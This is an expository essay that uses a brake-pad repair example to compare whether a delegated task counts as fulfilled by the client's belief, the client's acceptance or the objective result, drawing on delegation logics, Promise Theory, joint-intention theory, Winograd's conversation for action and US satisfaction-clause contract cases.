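# When a delegated task or commitment counts as fulfilled

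## What has to be judged when a task is handed over

Delegation means handing a task to someone else, who undertakes to carry it out. Employers delegate to employees, householders to builders, and computer programs now delegate to one another. A promise is much like this even when nobody asked for it, because one party owes another an action or a result. In each case, someone has to judge whether the party who took on the task has done it. The answer is usually obvious, but it may not be when the person who handed over the task is mistaken about the outcome, refuses to sign for the work, or cannot check it. People then need a standard of *fulfilment*, an account of what must be true for the other party to have done what it undertook.

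A car owner asks a mechanic to replace the worn brake pads on the front wheels. The owner is the *client*, the party who delegates the task and to whom the mechanic then owes something (philosophers and lawyers also write "promisee", "creditor" or "principal"). The mechanic is the *contractor*. The *goal condition*, p, is what the mechanic has undertaken to bring about. Here, p is that the car has new front brake pads of the right type, properly fitted. The owner no doubt cares about the pads only because they help stop the car, but what the mechanic agreed to do was replace them. The mechanic later gives a *completion report* by phoning to say that the new pads are in. The owner pays, collects the keys and drives home without having looked at the pads.

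### The structure of a delegation

Longin and Nguyen, in *Delegation as a communicative act*, use nearly the same example, an owner who wants a damaged car repaired. The core condition in their definition is that the client intends the contractor to perform a certain action so that a certain goal comes about. The owner therefore intends both an action by the mechanic and a resulting state of the car, and "so that" expresses the owner's assumption that the action will produce that state.

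Their remaining conditions separate delegating from merely counting on someone. The client must think it possible that the contractor will act, and must intend to let the contractor know of this reliance. The client must also intend to grant a permission that the contractor did not already have and that the client has the authority to give. An owner who parks outside the garage hoping somebody will notice the worn pads may be relying on the mechanic, but has delegated nothing. The permission condition suits car repair well, because a mechanic needs the owner's permission to take the wheels off, but it suits some errands less well, because a flatmate needs no permission to buy milk. Longin and Nguyen also describe a stronger form of delegation, based on an order, in which the client imposes an obligation and the contractor cannot refuse. Their example is a company president who sends an employee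 to a meeting with journalists.

The owner's request for the brake job does not by itself commit the mechanic, who can refuse. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) builds this rule into a protocol by which AI agents delegate tasks to one another. While a delegation has the status "requested", the receiving agent has no responsibility to fulfil it; the responsibility begins when both sides agree. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as transferring authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task.

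Longin and Nguyen set out when a client succeeds in delegating a task, but not when the contractor has fulfilled it. They also leave out the goal when they write their core condition as a formula, so reliance becomes the client's wanting the contractor to perform the action, whatever the action is for. Two people could therefore agree about what the owner did in asking and still disagree about whether the mechanic owes an afternoon's work or a car with new brake pads.

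Their notation for "agent i believes that φ" is Belᵢ φ. With only one client, the subscript is unnecessary, so Bel(p) means that the client believes that p. In their logic, a client cannot believe both p and not-p, but p does not follow from Bel(p), so a client can believe that the pads are new when they are not. A client can also have no view either way, so "the owner does not believe that the pads are new" is true both of an owner who thinks the mechanic is a cheat and of one who has not yet heard from the garage.

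### Four facts that usually arrive together

Usually the mechanic does the work, the car has new brake pads, the owner believes it does, and the owner accepts the work, for example by signing the job sheet. Any of these four facts can be missing while others hold, but they nearly always occur together, so people tend to treat any one of them as a sign of the rest.

Suppose the mechanic goes through every step of replacing the pads, but the supplier has packed pads for another model in the box and they do not fit properly. The mechanic has performed the action, or at least all of it that was up to the mechanic, but p is false. Or suppose the owner's brother fitted new pads the night before. Now p is true and the mechanic has done nothing. Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, treat the difference between action and result as basic. Their logic has separate operators for responsibility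 for an action and responsibility for a state of affairs. They deliberately put no logical link between the two, leaving it to a model of cause and effect to specify which actions lead to which results. They quote the philosopher C. L. Hamblin on the remarks that such cases provoke. Of the brother's pads one might say, as far as the mechanic is concerned, "It only came about by accident", and of the mechanic with the wrong box, "He did everything he could". Neither remark settles whether the mechanic has fulfilled the commitment, but they do show that people hesitate when the action and the result do not occur together.

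Accepting a repair is also different from believing it was done properly. An owner who needs the car for work the next morning may sign despite private doubts. Another may be sure that the brake pads are new and still refuse to sign because the bill is well over the estimate. Acceptance is something the owner does at a particular moment, often in writing, whereas belief is a state that nobody can adopt simply by choosing to.

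California's Bureau of Automotive Repair checks some of these facts separately when it tests garages. Its agents pose as customers and bring in cars whose faults the Bureau already knows. In Ratchet+Wrench's *California Auto Repair Shop Stripped of License* (2019), Bureau official Donald Johnson said the agents see whether the shop "successfully repairs the vehicle, repairs it properly, repairs it as invoiced". The first check concerns the result, the second how the shop did the work, and the third whether the invoice, which serves as the completion report, matches the repair.

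A repair shop can do the necessary work well and still fail by doing work that wasn't needed. According to ABC7 News, agents took a 2001 Toyota with worn front brake pads to a garage in Pacifica in February 2017. Investigators later alleged that the shop had replaced the front rotors and rebuilt a caliper unnecessarily. The owner called the accusations bogus, and lost the garage's licence in a settlement. Even if the allegations were true, the shop could have fitted the new front pads properly.

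### When the facts and the owner's belief part

Leave acceptance aside for a moment and take only the goal condition and the owner's belief about it. There are four combinations.

| | The owner believes that the pads are new | The owner does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **The pads are new** | The mechanic fits new pads and phones to say so. The owner takes the mechanic's word. | The mechanic fits new pads, but they squeal on the drive home and the owner concludes that the old ones are still there. |
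| **The pads are not new** | The mechanic leaves the old pads in and phones to say that the job is done. The owner takes the mechanic's word. | The mechanic leaves the old pads in, and the owner looks behind the wheel and recognises them. |

An owner who doubts the work because the new pads squeal is unfair to the mechanic, who may lose the money or the customer despite doing the job well. An owner who spots the old pads has a grievance and knows it. Most of the difficulty comes from *undetected non-performance*, in which the goal condition does not hold but the client believes that it does. Here, the old pads are still on the car and the owner believes they were replaced. This can look exactly like success to the owner, because the phone call, the invoice and the drive home are the same.

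Car repair is a standard example of this in economics. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, point out that the customer can observe afterwards only whether the problem still exists, and may be unable to observe whether the mechanic provided the promised treatment. Worn brake pads are an even harder case, because pads that are thin but not worn out still stop the car, so the owner may have had no symptom whose disappearance would indicate a repair.

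The Los Angeles Times reported a real case of this kind in *State Moves to Close 17 Brake Depot Stores*. Undercover agents took cars with worn brake pads and shoes to ten San Diego branches of a brake-repair chain, twice each. State officials alleged that the bills averaged $158 more than the simple reline that would have solved the problem, and that on several visits the shops charged for repairs they had not done and parts they had not replaced. The agents could find this out because their job was to check the work, whereas an ordinary customer with the same invoice would most likely have driven away satisfied.

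An honest contractor can also leave a task undone without anyone noticing. Suppose the yard holds two silver hatchbacks of the same model, and the mechanic fits the new pads to the wrong one. The mechanic then phones the owner and sincerely but falsely reports that the job is done. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) covers the same kind of mistake between software agents. In its template plans, an agent that has taken on a goal reports back when it *believes* that it has achieved the goal, and a further plan covers the case in which the requesting agent finds that the need is still there. The requester can take the belief to be out of date and ask again, try another agent, or tell the contractor that it may be wrong. Even an honest completion report conveys only what the contractor believes, so these remedies work only if the requester notices that the need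 remains. The car's owner notices nothing, because the thin old pads still stop the car.

### Fulfilment, evidence and permission to stop

"Is it done?" can be at least three questions: what makes the commitment fulfilled, what would justify a person in judging it fulfilled, and whether the contractor may now stop work and collect the money. People confuse these questions, and a good answer to one can be a bad answer to another.

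Having good grounds to judge that a task is done is different from the task being done. A careful owner might ask for the old brake pads back and receive a worn pair in a box. That is decent evidence that the mechanic has changed them, but the worn pair could have come off another car. A careless owner might believe the pads are new because of a horoscope and happen to be right. Tomašev and colleagues separate the two issues when they list the characteristics of tasks. They count the difficulty and cost of validating an outcome as one characteristic, and the extent to which success is a matter of preference or of objective fact as another. Their example of a highly subjective task is the design of a compelling logo, but a client can tell at a glance whether they like a logo. Whether the front pads are new is a matter of fact, and most owners would have to pay somebody to find out.

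Whether the parties may stop is a further question. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) analyses joint commitment to a goal. The commitment holds until both parties *mutually* believe (each believes it, believes that the other does, and so on) that they have achieved the goal, that they never will, or that their reason for pursuing it has gone. A party who privately discovers that the goal is achieved takes on a new commitment to let the other know, which explains why the mechanic phones. The parties can also be free to stop when the task is unfulfilled. If a lorry crushes the car in the garage yard, owner and mechanic can agree that the job has become impossible and drop it, although the mechanic has not replaced the pads. And since the theory allows agents to hold incorrect beliefs, the commitment can end with the old pads still in place if owner and mechanic mutually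 believe that the right hatchback got the new ones.

The same gap appears with a single agent. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) define a "blindly committed" agent as one who keeps an intention until she believes she has achieved it. If she does not put things off forever, they can prove that she will eventually believe she has succeeded. To prove that she actually succeeds, they have to add an axiom that her beliefs are true, which they concede real agents often find hard to satisfy. A rule for when a mechanic should put the tools away can refer to what the mechanic believes, since a mechanic has nothing else to go on, but believing that the pads are on the car does not make it true.

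In the protocol of Nguyen and colleagues, the record of a commitment states the outcome that the client agent requested and, separately, a criterion of completion. The contractor agent submits evidence, and the commitment counts as discharged only after the client agent verifies that the evidence meets the criterion. If forged evidence passed this check, the protocol would record the commitment as discharged even though the requested outcome was missing.

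Payment and cancellation are part of the question of whether the mechanic may stop work. The owner may pay in advance, at the counter or in instalments, depending on what the two of them arranged. An owner who cancels the job *releases* the mechanic, who may go home even though the old brake pads are still on the car.

There are three candidate criteria for when a commitment is fulfilled. Under the *belief criterion*, it is fulfilled when the client believes that the goal condition holds. Under the *acceptance criterion*, it is fulfilled when the client declares the work satisfactory. Under the *objective criterion*, it is fulfilled when the goal condition holds, whatever anyone believes or declares. When the mechanic leaves the old pads in and reports the job done, the commitment is fulfilled under the belief criterion for as long as the owner believes the report, and under the acceptance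 criterion if the owner has signed the job sheet. Under the objective criterion, it is unfulfilled throughout.

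## The view that the client's belief settles it

The belief criterion looks implausible when a mechanic leaves the old brake pads in and phones the owner to say they are new, because the lie would then fulfil the commitment. But the criterion still has a good deal in its favour. The owner wanted the brake job for their own purposes, and it seems natural that the person whose purposes a job serves should judge whether it has been done.

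The owner also has to decide whether to pay, whether to book another garage, and whether to drive over the mountains at the weekend, and can base these decisions only on the information they have. An owner who wrongly thinks the old pads are still there will stay at home, however good the new ones are.

Another argument for this view is that people can judge the facts only through somebody's belief about them. Suppose an inspector takes the wheel off and reports that the pads are old. The inspector has looked at the metal, perhaps measured it with a gauge, and formed a belief. Anyone who doubts the gauge has to test it with another instrument. Mark Burgess, a physicist and computer scientist, made this point more generally in a 2024 interview, NLnet's *Mark Burgess*. People who hand the job of checking to a machine have to trust the machine, he said, so "it's trust all the way down". If somebody's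 belief has to decide the matter, the client's has a better claim than most.

### Promise Theory

Promise Theory comes close to the belief criterion. Burgess proposed it in 2004 in connection with CFEngine, software that manages the computers in data centres. Other researchers were describing such systems in terms of obligations and commands. Burgess thought this unrealistic for machines that act on their own, since a command has no effect unless the machine carries it out. His theory starts instead from autonomous agents that tell one another what they intend to do.

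*A static Theory of Promises* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2008) defines a promise as an intention, or what looks like one, that an agent has made known to others. Its *body* describes what the agent promises, and its *scope* is the set of agents who know of it. The agents can be people or programs, and the paper extends the idea to objects. For example, the coloured bands on a resistor count as a promise that its resistance is 500 ohms, give or take 5%.

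An agent counts a promise as kept if, in that agent's assessment, something somebody does or some state of affairs that comes about complies with the promise's body. An assessment is an agent's subjective statement about whether an intention was fulfilled. Bergstra and Burgess call it less quantitative than a verification. They do not require it to rest on observation, and say it "might or might not be rationally obtained". Two agents may therefore disagree about whether a promise was kept, and Bergstra and Burgess do not see this as a fault in the promise. They think requiring the promiser to have had something to do with the result is plausible but not strictly necessary, so new pads fitted by the owner's brother could count.

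They do define keeping a promise "in absolute terms", but by this they mean only that every agent in its scope assesses it as kept. A promise is broken when no agent in its scope could take a reasonable perspective, then or later, from which it counts as kept. These definitions give odd results in the garage example. When the mechanic lies, the promise is kept for the owner but not for the mechanic, so it is not kept in absolute terms. It is not broken either, because the owner has a phone call and an invoice and can reasonably count it as kept. When the mechanic honestly fits the pads to the wrong silver hatchback, everyone in the scope agrees that the promise is kept, so it is kept in absolute terms even though the owner's car still has its old pads.

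Strictly, an assessment is a statement, and an owner could make one without believing it. But Bergstra and Burgess use assessments to explain how agents come to trust one another, and insincere assessments would not serve that purpose. *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals* (Bergstra and Burgess 2014) gives an example in which an adviser promises a user that a program is adequate for a task. The user's trust in the adviser, on a scale from −2 to 2, starts at 1. The program fails, the user assesses the promise as not kept, and trust falls to 0. When the adviser recommends a second program, the user refuses to install it. In another version, the user first succeeds with a different program the adviser recommended. Trust rises to 2, the same failure lowers it only to 1, and the user installs the next program, which works. The user's next step depends entirely on the user's own assessments,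 as one would expect from the argument from the client's decisions.

*Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess 2026) restates the theory for people who work alongside software agents, including language models. Its basic rule is that an agent can make promises only about itself. A sender S offers something with body b, written S —(+b)→ R, and the receiver R accepts all or part of it, written R —(−b)→ S. No agent can observe the inside of another. R observes what it receives and forms an assessment, α_R, where the subscript shows whose assessment it is.

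Burgess concludes from this that the agent on the receiving end ultimately decides the outcome, which he calls the Downstream Principle. A user who gets a bad answer from a chatbot should not blame the chatbot, because the user chose to rely on it. Machines can assess people in the same way. An AI agent waiting for a person's promised reply may conclude that the person has taken too long and go elsewhere, though the person may well think there was plenty of time left.

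### When an agent may drop a goal

The belief criterion can also seem to follow from a well-known theory of commitment in artificial intelligence. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, describe how an agent is committed to its goals by stating when it can drop them. Levesque and colleagues use a slightly altered version of their definition. An agent x has p as a *persistent goal*, relative to a reason q, if the following hold:

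1. x believes that p is false: Bel(x, ¬p).
2. x wants p to be true at some point: Goal(x, ◇p), where ◇ means "now or at some later time".
3. x goes on wanting this until x believes that p is true, Bel(x, p), or that p will never be true, Bel(x, □¬p), or that the reason has gone, Bel(x, ¬q).

Before starting work, the mechanic believes the car does not have new pads and wants it to have them. The mechanic keeps this goal until one of three beliefs lets them stop: that the new pads are on, that nobody makes pads for this model any more, or that the owner has sold the car and no longer cares.

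The joint version is harder to state. Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate without being a team, whereas a convoy seems to act more like a single agent, as Cohen and Levesque (1991) observe in *Teamwork*. Levesque and colleagues imagine one driver leading another until the second knows the way home. If each merely intends to do their part, the second may recognise a street, think the goal has been achieved and pull over to enjoy the scenery, leaving the first with no idea what has happened. Or the second may stop because of engine trouble, and the first may conclude that the second now knows the way and drive on.

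Joint commitment cannot be defined by treating the pair as a single agent and replacing belief with *mutual* belief in the individual definition. Suppose one driver privately discovers that the goal is impossible. That driver has to give it up, so the two no longer share the goal, although they do not yet mutually believe that it is impossible. But the definition requires the shared goal to last until they do, so it would imply that they were never jointly committed.

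Levesque and colleagues therefore weaken what each party can count on from the other. A party has p as a *weak goal* if it does not yet believe that p is true and wants it to be, if it believes that p is true and wants both parties to mutually believe this, or if it believes that p is impossible and wants both parties to mutually believe that. Two parties have a *joint persistent goal* if they mutually believe that p is false and that both want p to be true, and if they continue to mutually believe that each has at least the weak goal until they mutually believe that p is achieved, impossible or pointless. Given some further conditions, Levesque and colleagues can prove the duty to report, which requires the mechanic to phone the owner and the second driver in the convoy to signal before turning off.

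Applying the result to contracts, they write that one must not only achieve the agreed goal but also be prepared to show the other party that one has. This explains why contracts usually specify something concrete to deliver, and why a contract merely to think about something would be strange. A defender of the belief criterion may welcome this, since it means that a mechanic who fits the pads and tells nobody has not finished. But it also counts against the criterion, because if achieving the goal were just the client's believing it achieved, showing the client could not be a further requirement.

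### From the rule to the criterion

According to the second clause of the persistent goal, the agent wants p. The third clause has the agent stop when it believes that p, but this doesn't mean that achieving p consists in believing it. An agent who wanted only to believe that p would have a different goal, Goal(x, ◇Bel(x, p)). Agents in this theory have perfect insight into their own beliefs, so an agent who wanted only to believe that the pads were new could never be wrong about having succeeded, whereas an agent who wants the pads to *be* new can be wrong, since the theory allows false beliefs about the world. The agent who wanted only the belief could also get it by asking the mechanic to lie convincingly, which is not why people take their cars to a garage.

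The other grounds on which the mechanic may stop also count against this reading, since a mechanic who stops because the car has been crushed has not replaced the pads. Only one of the beliefs that permit the mechanic to stop looks like success, and it does so because it is the belief that the pads have been replaced.

The theory also does not single out the client's belief. In the individual version, the relevant belief belongs to whoever has the goal, so if the mechanic has the goal, the mechanic's belief counts and not the client's. In the joint version, the belief must be mutual. A mechanic who knows that the old pads are still on does not share the owner's belief, so there is no mutual belief and the mechanic is not permitted to stop. If the joint rule were treated as a definition of fulfilment, it would exclude the case of the lying mechanic but still count the job as done when a mechanic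 had worked on the wrong car by honest mistake. Levesque and colleagues say that their account gives no criteria for avoiding deception. They also assume, for simplicity, that the parties can always reach the "correct" mutual belief, a qualification that would be redundant if success required only mutual belief.

The argument from access goes wrong in much the same way. Every judgement about the pads is somebody's judgement, but it does not follow that the judgement makes the pads new. Similarly, every reading of a pad's thickness comes from some gauge, yet a faulty gauge does not change how thick the pad is.

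### What the belief is about

The owner believes that the mechanic has fulfilled the commitment. What exactly does the owner believe? Write F for "the commitment is fulfilled", and suppose that F means no more than that the client believes F:

F if and only if Bel(F).

Substituting the right-hand side for F gives "the owner believes that the owner believes that...", and repeating the substitution never introduces a condition on the brake pads. The formula is equally consistent with an owner who believes F and one who does not. Nothing about the car could count for or against either owner's position, so a careful owner who wanted to form the right belief would not know what to check.

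The belief criterion avoids the circle, because it gives the belief something else to be about:

F if and only if Bel(p),

where p is the goal condition. But p is true or false depending on the car, so the owner's belief can be false. There is no contradiction in counting the commitment as fulfilled even then. It is just hard to see why anyone would accept it, and the owner certainly won't. Suppose the owner believes the mechanic on Tuesday and looks behind the wheel on Friday. The criterion implies that the commitment was fulfilled on Tuesday and stopped being fulfilled on Friday, though nothing happened to the pads in between. The owner's own conclusion will be that the mechanic never did the job.

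If the belief also had to last, whether the mechanic fulfilled the commitment on Tuesday would depend on whether the owner checked the pads later in the week. The mechanic could then make the commitment more likely to count as fulfilled by making the old pads harder to see.

Some goals are about the client's state of mind. If the owner had asked the mechanic to explain the brakes until the owner felt confident about them, the goal condition p would be the owner's confidence. The mechanic would then have to change what the owner thinks, but only because p is about the owner's state of mind in this case, and the objective criterion would give the same result.

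The circularity is more direct in Promise Theory. Bergstra and Burgess define keeping a promise in terms of an agent's assessment, and an assessment as a statement about whether an intention was *fulfilled*. If "fulfilled" here means the same as "kept", each definition depends on the other. The natural solution is to say that the agent assesses whether what happened complies with the body of the promise, and that the agent can be wrong about this.

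Bergstra and Burgess still seem to need a fact about whether the promise was kept that is separate from the user's assessment. In their example of the adviser, the program fails, the user observes the failure, and only then assesses the promise as not kept. In the same paper they say that updating trust requires a "sound" assessment. Burgess also describes how CFEngine takes a computer from whatever state it is in to the promised state, and leaves it alone if it is already there. In his notation, π̂|q⟩ ↦ |q_π⟩ and π̂|q_π⟩ ↦ |q_π⟩, where q is the starting state and q_π is the promised one. Whether the computer is in state q_π does not depend on the operator's opinion, which appears in neither formula.

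### Fulfilment relative to an assessor

A defender of Promise Theory can reply that the circle appears only if we expect fulfilment to be a fact independent of any observer. "Kept" may be more like "on the left". A garage can be to the left of a church from one side of the road and to the right from the other, and there is no further question of which it really is. Bergstra and Burgess include this relativity in the heading of their definition, which refers to keeping a promise "relative to an observing agent". On this reading, an assessment does have content, namely that what happened complies with the promise's body, but there are no verdicts on compliance apart from those of particular agents.

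This is a good reply, and it is right for some disagreements. Burgess points out that the sender and the receiver each have their own language and may attach different meanings to the same words. The owner says "new pads" and means the manufacturer's own, while the mechanic thinks it means any new pads that fit. Each may be right by their own understanding of the promise, and an outsider might have nothing to add.

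But these two disagree about what the mechanic promised. When a mechanic lies to an owner, they agree about what was promised, and the owner is wrong about the car. The difference is clearer with the resistor. A resistance of 500 ohms, give or take 5%, means anything from 475 to 525 ohms. Two engineers may disagree about the temperature at which this is supposed to hold, and there may be no answer until they settle on one. Once they have, a 600-ohm resistor is outside the range. If one engineer has only read the coloured bands and believes it is inside, that view is not as good as the view of a colleague who has measured it properly.

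The owner's change of mind is also awkward for the relativist's reply. Since assessments are made at particular times, the relativist has to say that the promise was kept for the owner as of Tuesday but not as of Friday. Tastes can change this way without any earlier mistake, as when someone stops liking olives. But the owner thinks Tuesday's belief was mistaken, and can point to a pad with years of wear on it as evidence.

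Then there is the question of why anybody would check. Burgess treats trust as a way of saving the work of checking, and gives a formula for how often a receiver should look:

v = √(2(V_R − V_S − risk)/ρ).

Here V_S is the receiver's assessment of the sender's reliability, V_R its assessment of its own effort in accepting the promise, "risk" the risk it is willing to bear, and ρ a scaling factor. The less reliable the sender seems, the more often the receiver checks, and a receiver with complete trust doesn't check at all. If the receiver's assessment settled whether the promise was kept, it is unclear why the receiver would check. The relativist can answer that the owner checks now to avoid a worse assessment later, when the brakes begin to grind. That is reasonable for failures that will come to light, but not for those that never will, and even in the first case the later assessment will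 be worse because the pads are thin. Burgess himself warns that other agents can trick an agent through its assessments, as dishonest contractors do, but an owner can be tricked about the pads only by being wrong about them.

Even if the reply succeeded, it would not establish the belief criterion. Relativity gives the client no special standing, since the mechanic's assessment is an assessment too. The promisee need not even be among those whose agreement makes a promise "absolutely" kept. In an example from Bergstra and Burgess, somebody tells a third party about plans for a friend's surprise birthday party, and the friend is outside the scope of the resulting promise. If the car's owner hears the new pads squeal and wrongly decides that they are the old ones, the promise is kept for the mechanic and not kept for the owner. That does not help them settle an argument about money, for which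 they need a rule about whose assessment counts. The Downstream Principle is not such a rule, because it concerns the client's power over what happens next, which clients have even when they are mistaken.

The owner and the mechanic could agree that the owner's judgement will decide whether the job is done. But the owner's private belief is a poor basis for that agreement because, on Burgess's own premise, the mechanic cannot observe it. A signature on the job sheet would be a better basis, since the mechanic can see it.

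## The view that the client's acceptance settles it

Under the acceptance criterion, whether a mechanic has fulfilled a commitment depends on whether the client declares the work satisfactory, for example by signing for it. A signature has a definite date, which a belief seldom has. But a client can withhold acceptance in bad faith, to delay paying for work they know is good, or accept work without being convinced it is satisfactory. A warehouse clerk may sign for thirty deliveries a day without opening a box or having any view about the contents.

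### The conversation for action

The computer scientist Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores set out the best-known account of work that ends with the client's acceptance in a 1986 book. Winograd (1987) explains it to designers of office software in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*. The account rests on speech act theory, which treats speaking as a way of doing things. Someone who promises commits to a future action, and someone who asserts something commits to its being true. A declaration makes something true, as when a registrar pronounces a couple married.

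A "conversation for action" is a sequence of such acts between a client and a contractor. In the garage it goes like this:

1. *Request.* The owner asks for new front pads. Both parties take the request to carry certain *conditions of satisfaction*, which describe what the mechanic is to do.
2. *Promise.* The mechanic agrees, and is now committed to meeting the conditions. The mechanic could instead decline, which ends the conversation, or make a counter-offer, such as doing the job on Thursday. The owner may accept the counter-offer, cancel the request or reply with another offer.
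3. *Report of completion.* The mechanic tells the owner that the pads are in. This is an assertion, so it can be false.
4. *Declaration of satisfaction.* The owner declares that the work is satisfactory, and the conversation reaches its successful end. If the owner declines the report instead, the conversation goes back to where it stood after the promise, with the mechanic still committed.

Either party can propose new conditions or back out. Backing out also completes the conversation, because neither party is then waiting for the other, even though the owner has not got what they asked for. As Winograd writes, "Completion does not guarantee satisfaction." Some steps can be silent. If the owner can see the result, the mechanic need not report it, and if enough time passes without a complaint, both may assume the owner is satisfied. It can then be nearly as hard to tell when the owner accepted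 the work as when the owner came to believe in it.

Every step in the sequence is something one party says, or a silence that the other party takes to mean the same thing. Winograd places the actual work outside the structure. This was useful for The Coordinator, a message program built on the theory. A user who received a request got a menu with options such as promising, declining, making a counter-offer and reporting completion. The program did not interpret the text of messages, but it could track who had promised something, by what date, and whose turn it was to reply. Its only information about whether anyone had done the work came from what users reported.

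*The Action Workflow Approach to Workflow Management Technology* (Medina-Mora, Winograd and colleagues, 1992) turned the conversation into a loop with four phases: proposal, agreement, performance and satisfaction. In the performance phase, the contractor declares the action complete, and in the satisfaction phase, the client declares the completion satisfactory. In this model, a company's work consists of many linked loops.

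Their main example is the review of a job candidate. A personnel director asks a manager to run the review, and the manager schedules the interviews before agreeing, in order to promise a date. Each interviewer has a smaller loop, and submitting an evaluation form counts as declaring it complete. An interviewer who is a day late gets a reminder. Once all the forms are in, the system declares the review complete and prompts the director to say whether it was satisfactory. An interviewer who filled in the form without meeting the candidate would move the process along just as well, and although the director might notice, the status of the loops would not show it.

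Sull and Spinosa (2007), in *Promise-Based Management*, apply the same ideas to running a company. Client and contractor first reach a "meeting of minds" about what the client wants and why. They keep talking while the contractor does the work, in case priorities change. The contractor then declares the work complete. In the last phase, "closing the loop", the client publicly declares whether the contractor has delivered. When Sull and Spinosa asked hundreds of managers what share of the commitments made to them they could rely on, the typical answer was about 50%.

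They trace some of this to managers who will not express dissatisfaction in public. That is a sensible complaint, but someone who holds the acceptance criterion can't make it in the same way. If a manager's polite "thank you, that's fine" were enough to fulfil a commitment, people who did bad work would have kept their commitments whenever the manager thanked them for it.

### What a declaration can do

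Acceptance is useful because it lets each party know that the other considers the task finished. In the convoy that Levesque and colleagues describe, each driver needs to know that the other knows the trip is over. A declaration in front of both drivers gives them that knowledge, which private beliefs cannot. Similarly, once the owner has signed, the mechanic can clear the bay and start on the next car without worrying that the owner will complain six months later that they were never quite happy with the job.

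A second argument is that people often learn what they want only during the work. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Using Commitments to Manage Across Units* counts work as non-routine to the extent that people cannot fully specify the outcome, or the best way to reach it, in advance. A couple who have ordered a new kitchen may realise when they see the first cupboard that they chose the wrong handles. If the goal condition were fixed on the day they ordered, the joiner would have to fit handles the couple no longer wanted. Letting the client decide at the end seems to avoid this.

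But Sull and Spinosa's examples of refinement don't work that way. Onset Ventures, a Californian firm that invests in young technology companies, pays out its money in rounds. At the start of each round it negotiates a few objectives with the entrepreneur, such as signing up five reference customers. The objectives usually change between rounds, but within a round they are "ironclad". Whether five customers have signed by the end of the round is a plain fact. Similarly, Winograd lets either party *propose* new conditions, but that doesn't let the client impose them. When the couple and the joiner agree on different handles, they change what the joiner has undertaken to do, and the kitchen must match the new agreement. If the couple could revise the order through their final verdict, the joiner would never know what the job was.

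The third argument is more philosophical. A declaration changes something, whereas an owner's belief about the pads cannot change the pads. Sull and Spinosa give the example of a baseball umpire, who they say changes reality by calling a strike. Perhaps acceptance makes a job done in the same way that the umpire's call makes the pitch a strike. If so, someone who pointed out that the old pads were still on the car would be like a spectator insisting that the ball was wide.

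This argument is better than any available for the belief criterion, but spectators and umpires do talk about bad calls. They can because the rules define a strike, partly by where the ball went, and the umpire's job is to apply that definition. A call can therefore be wrong even though it is final for the score. The owner's signature could likewise settle the bill for good, if the two of them had agreed that it would, even though the car still had its old brake pads.

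### Clauses that make payment depend on satisfaction

Some contracts expressly require payment only if the client is satisfied. Justice Marston wrote the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion on one such agreement in *Gibson v. Cranage* (1878). Gibson had approached Cranage and asked to make an enlarged portrait of Cranage's dead daughter from a small photograph. By Cranage's account, Gibson told him there was no risk, because Cranage need not take the picture or pay for it unless it was perfectly satisfactory to him in every particular. Gibson hardly disputed this.

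Cranage disliked the finished portrait. Gibson could not find out exactly what was wrong with it, and sent it back to the artist for changes. The next day Gibson received a letter from Cranage cancelling the order. When the altered picture arrived, Cranage would not look at it until the trial, when he found the same faults. The court ruled for Cranage. Marston accepted that the picture might be excellent and that Cranage perhaps ought to have liked it, but under the agreement Cranage "was the only person who had the right to decide this question".

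What mattered in *Gibson* was whether Cranage was actually dissatisfied, rather than whether he said so, even though the case looks like the strongest possible support for the acceptance criterion. Page, in *Necessity Of Genuine Dissatisfaction*, a section of an older treatise on contracts, reports that courts prefer to read these clauses as requiring real dissatisfaction, even in matters of artistic taste. If Cranage had loved the portrait but told Gibson it was hopeless to save the money, he would have refused it in the same words, and on Page's rule he would have owed the price. The goal condition was that Cranage should like the portrait. His refusal was evidence of whether he did, and a refusal is usually the best evidence there is.

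The California Supreme Court applied the same test of good faith to a commercial judgement in *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), where a purchase of land depended on the buyer's obtaining satisfactory leases. The court thought a reasonable man's opinion could not serve as the standard because whether a lease is satisfactory depends on too many things, such as its length, the rent, and the tenant's finances and line of business. The honesty requirement also answers the objection that a promise to pay "if I am satisfied" promises nothing, since a buyer who is satisfied has to go through with the purchase.

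For factory walls, US courts mostly use a different standard. The leading example is *Morin Bldg. Products Co., Inc. v. Baystone Const., Inc* (1983), in which the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied Indiana law. General Motors hired Baystone to extend a Chevrolet plant in Muncie, and Baystone hired Morin to put up the aluminium walls. The contract called for unpainted "mill finish" siding to match the existing metal. It made the work subject to the final approval of General Motors' architect or agent, whose decision on "artistic effect" was to be final if within the terms of the contract. After Morin put up the walls, General Motors' representative rejected the siding because the finish did not look uniform in bright sunlight from an acute angle. Baystone hired another firm to replace it and refused to pay Morin the remaining $23,000.

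Morin sued and won. The appeal was about the judge's instruction to the jury, which Whitney's *Case brief* reproduces. The judge told the jurors to ask whether the owner, "as a reasonable person, should have been satisfied", not whether the owner was in fact satisfied. The appeals court approved the instruction, so Morin kept its judgment. There was plenty of evidence that the rejection was unreasonable. The building was a factory, and the trade's definition of mill finish allows it to vary from sheet to sheet and even within one sheet.

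The court drew its rule from section 228 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. Under that section, a court should prefer to read the clause as requiring only work that would satisfy a reasonable person in the client's position, if it is practicable to apply that test. A minority of courts hold that the client may reject the work, however unreasonably, as long as the rejection is honest.

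According to the Seventh Circuit, the purpose of the majority rule is to approximate what the parties would have agreed if they had thought about the problem. The court denied that the rule exists to protect weak parties, and Morin was in any case a substantial company operating in several states. Uniform mill finish may be impossible to achieve, so a subcontractor who risked rejection over it would have charged more, and General Motors would have paid extra for a freedom it had little use for. The court said that even an unreasonable rejection would have stood if the parties had meant to let General Motors' representative reject the walls on private taste. But the words about artistic effect were item 17 in a list of conditions on a general-purpose form, and the court doubted that anyone had meant them to cover the look of a plain factory wall.

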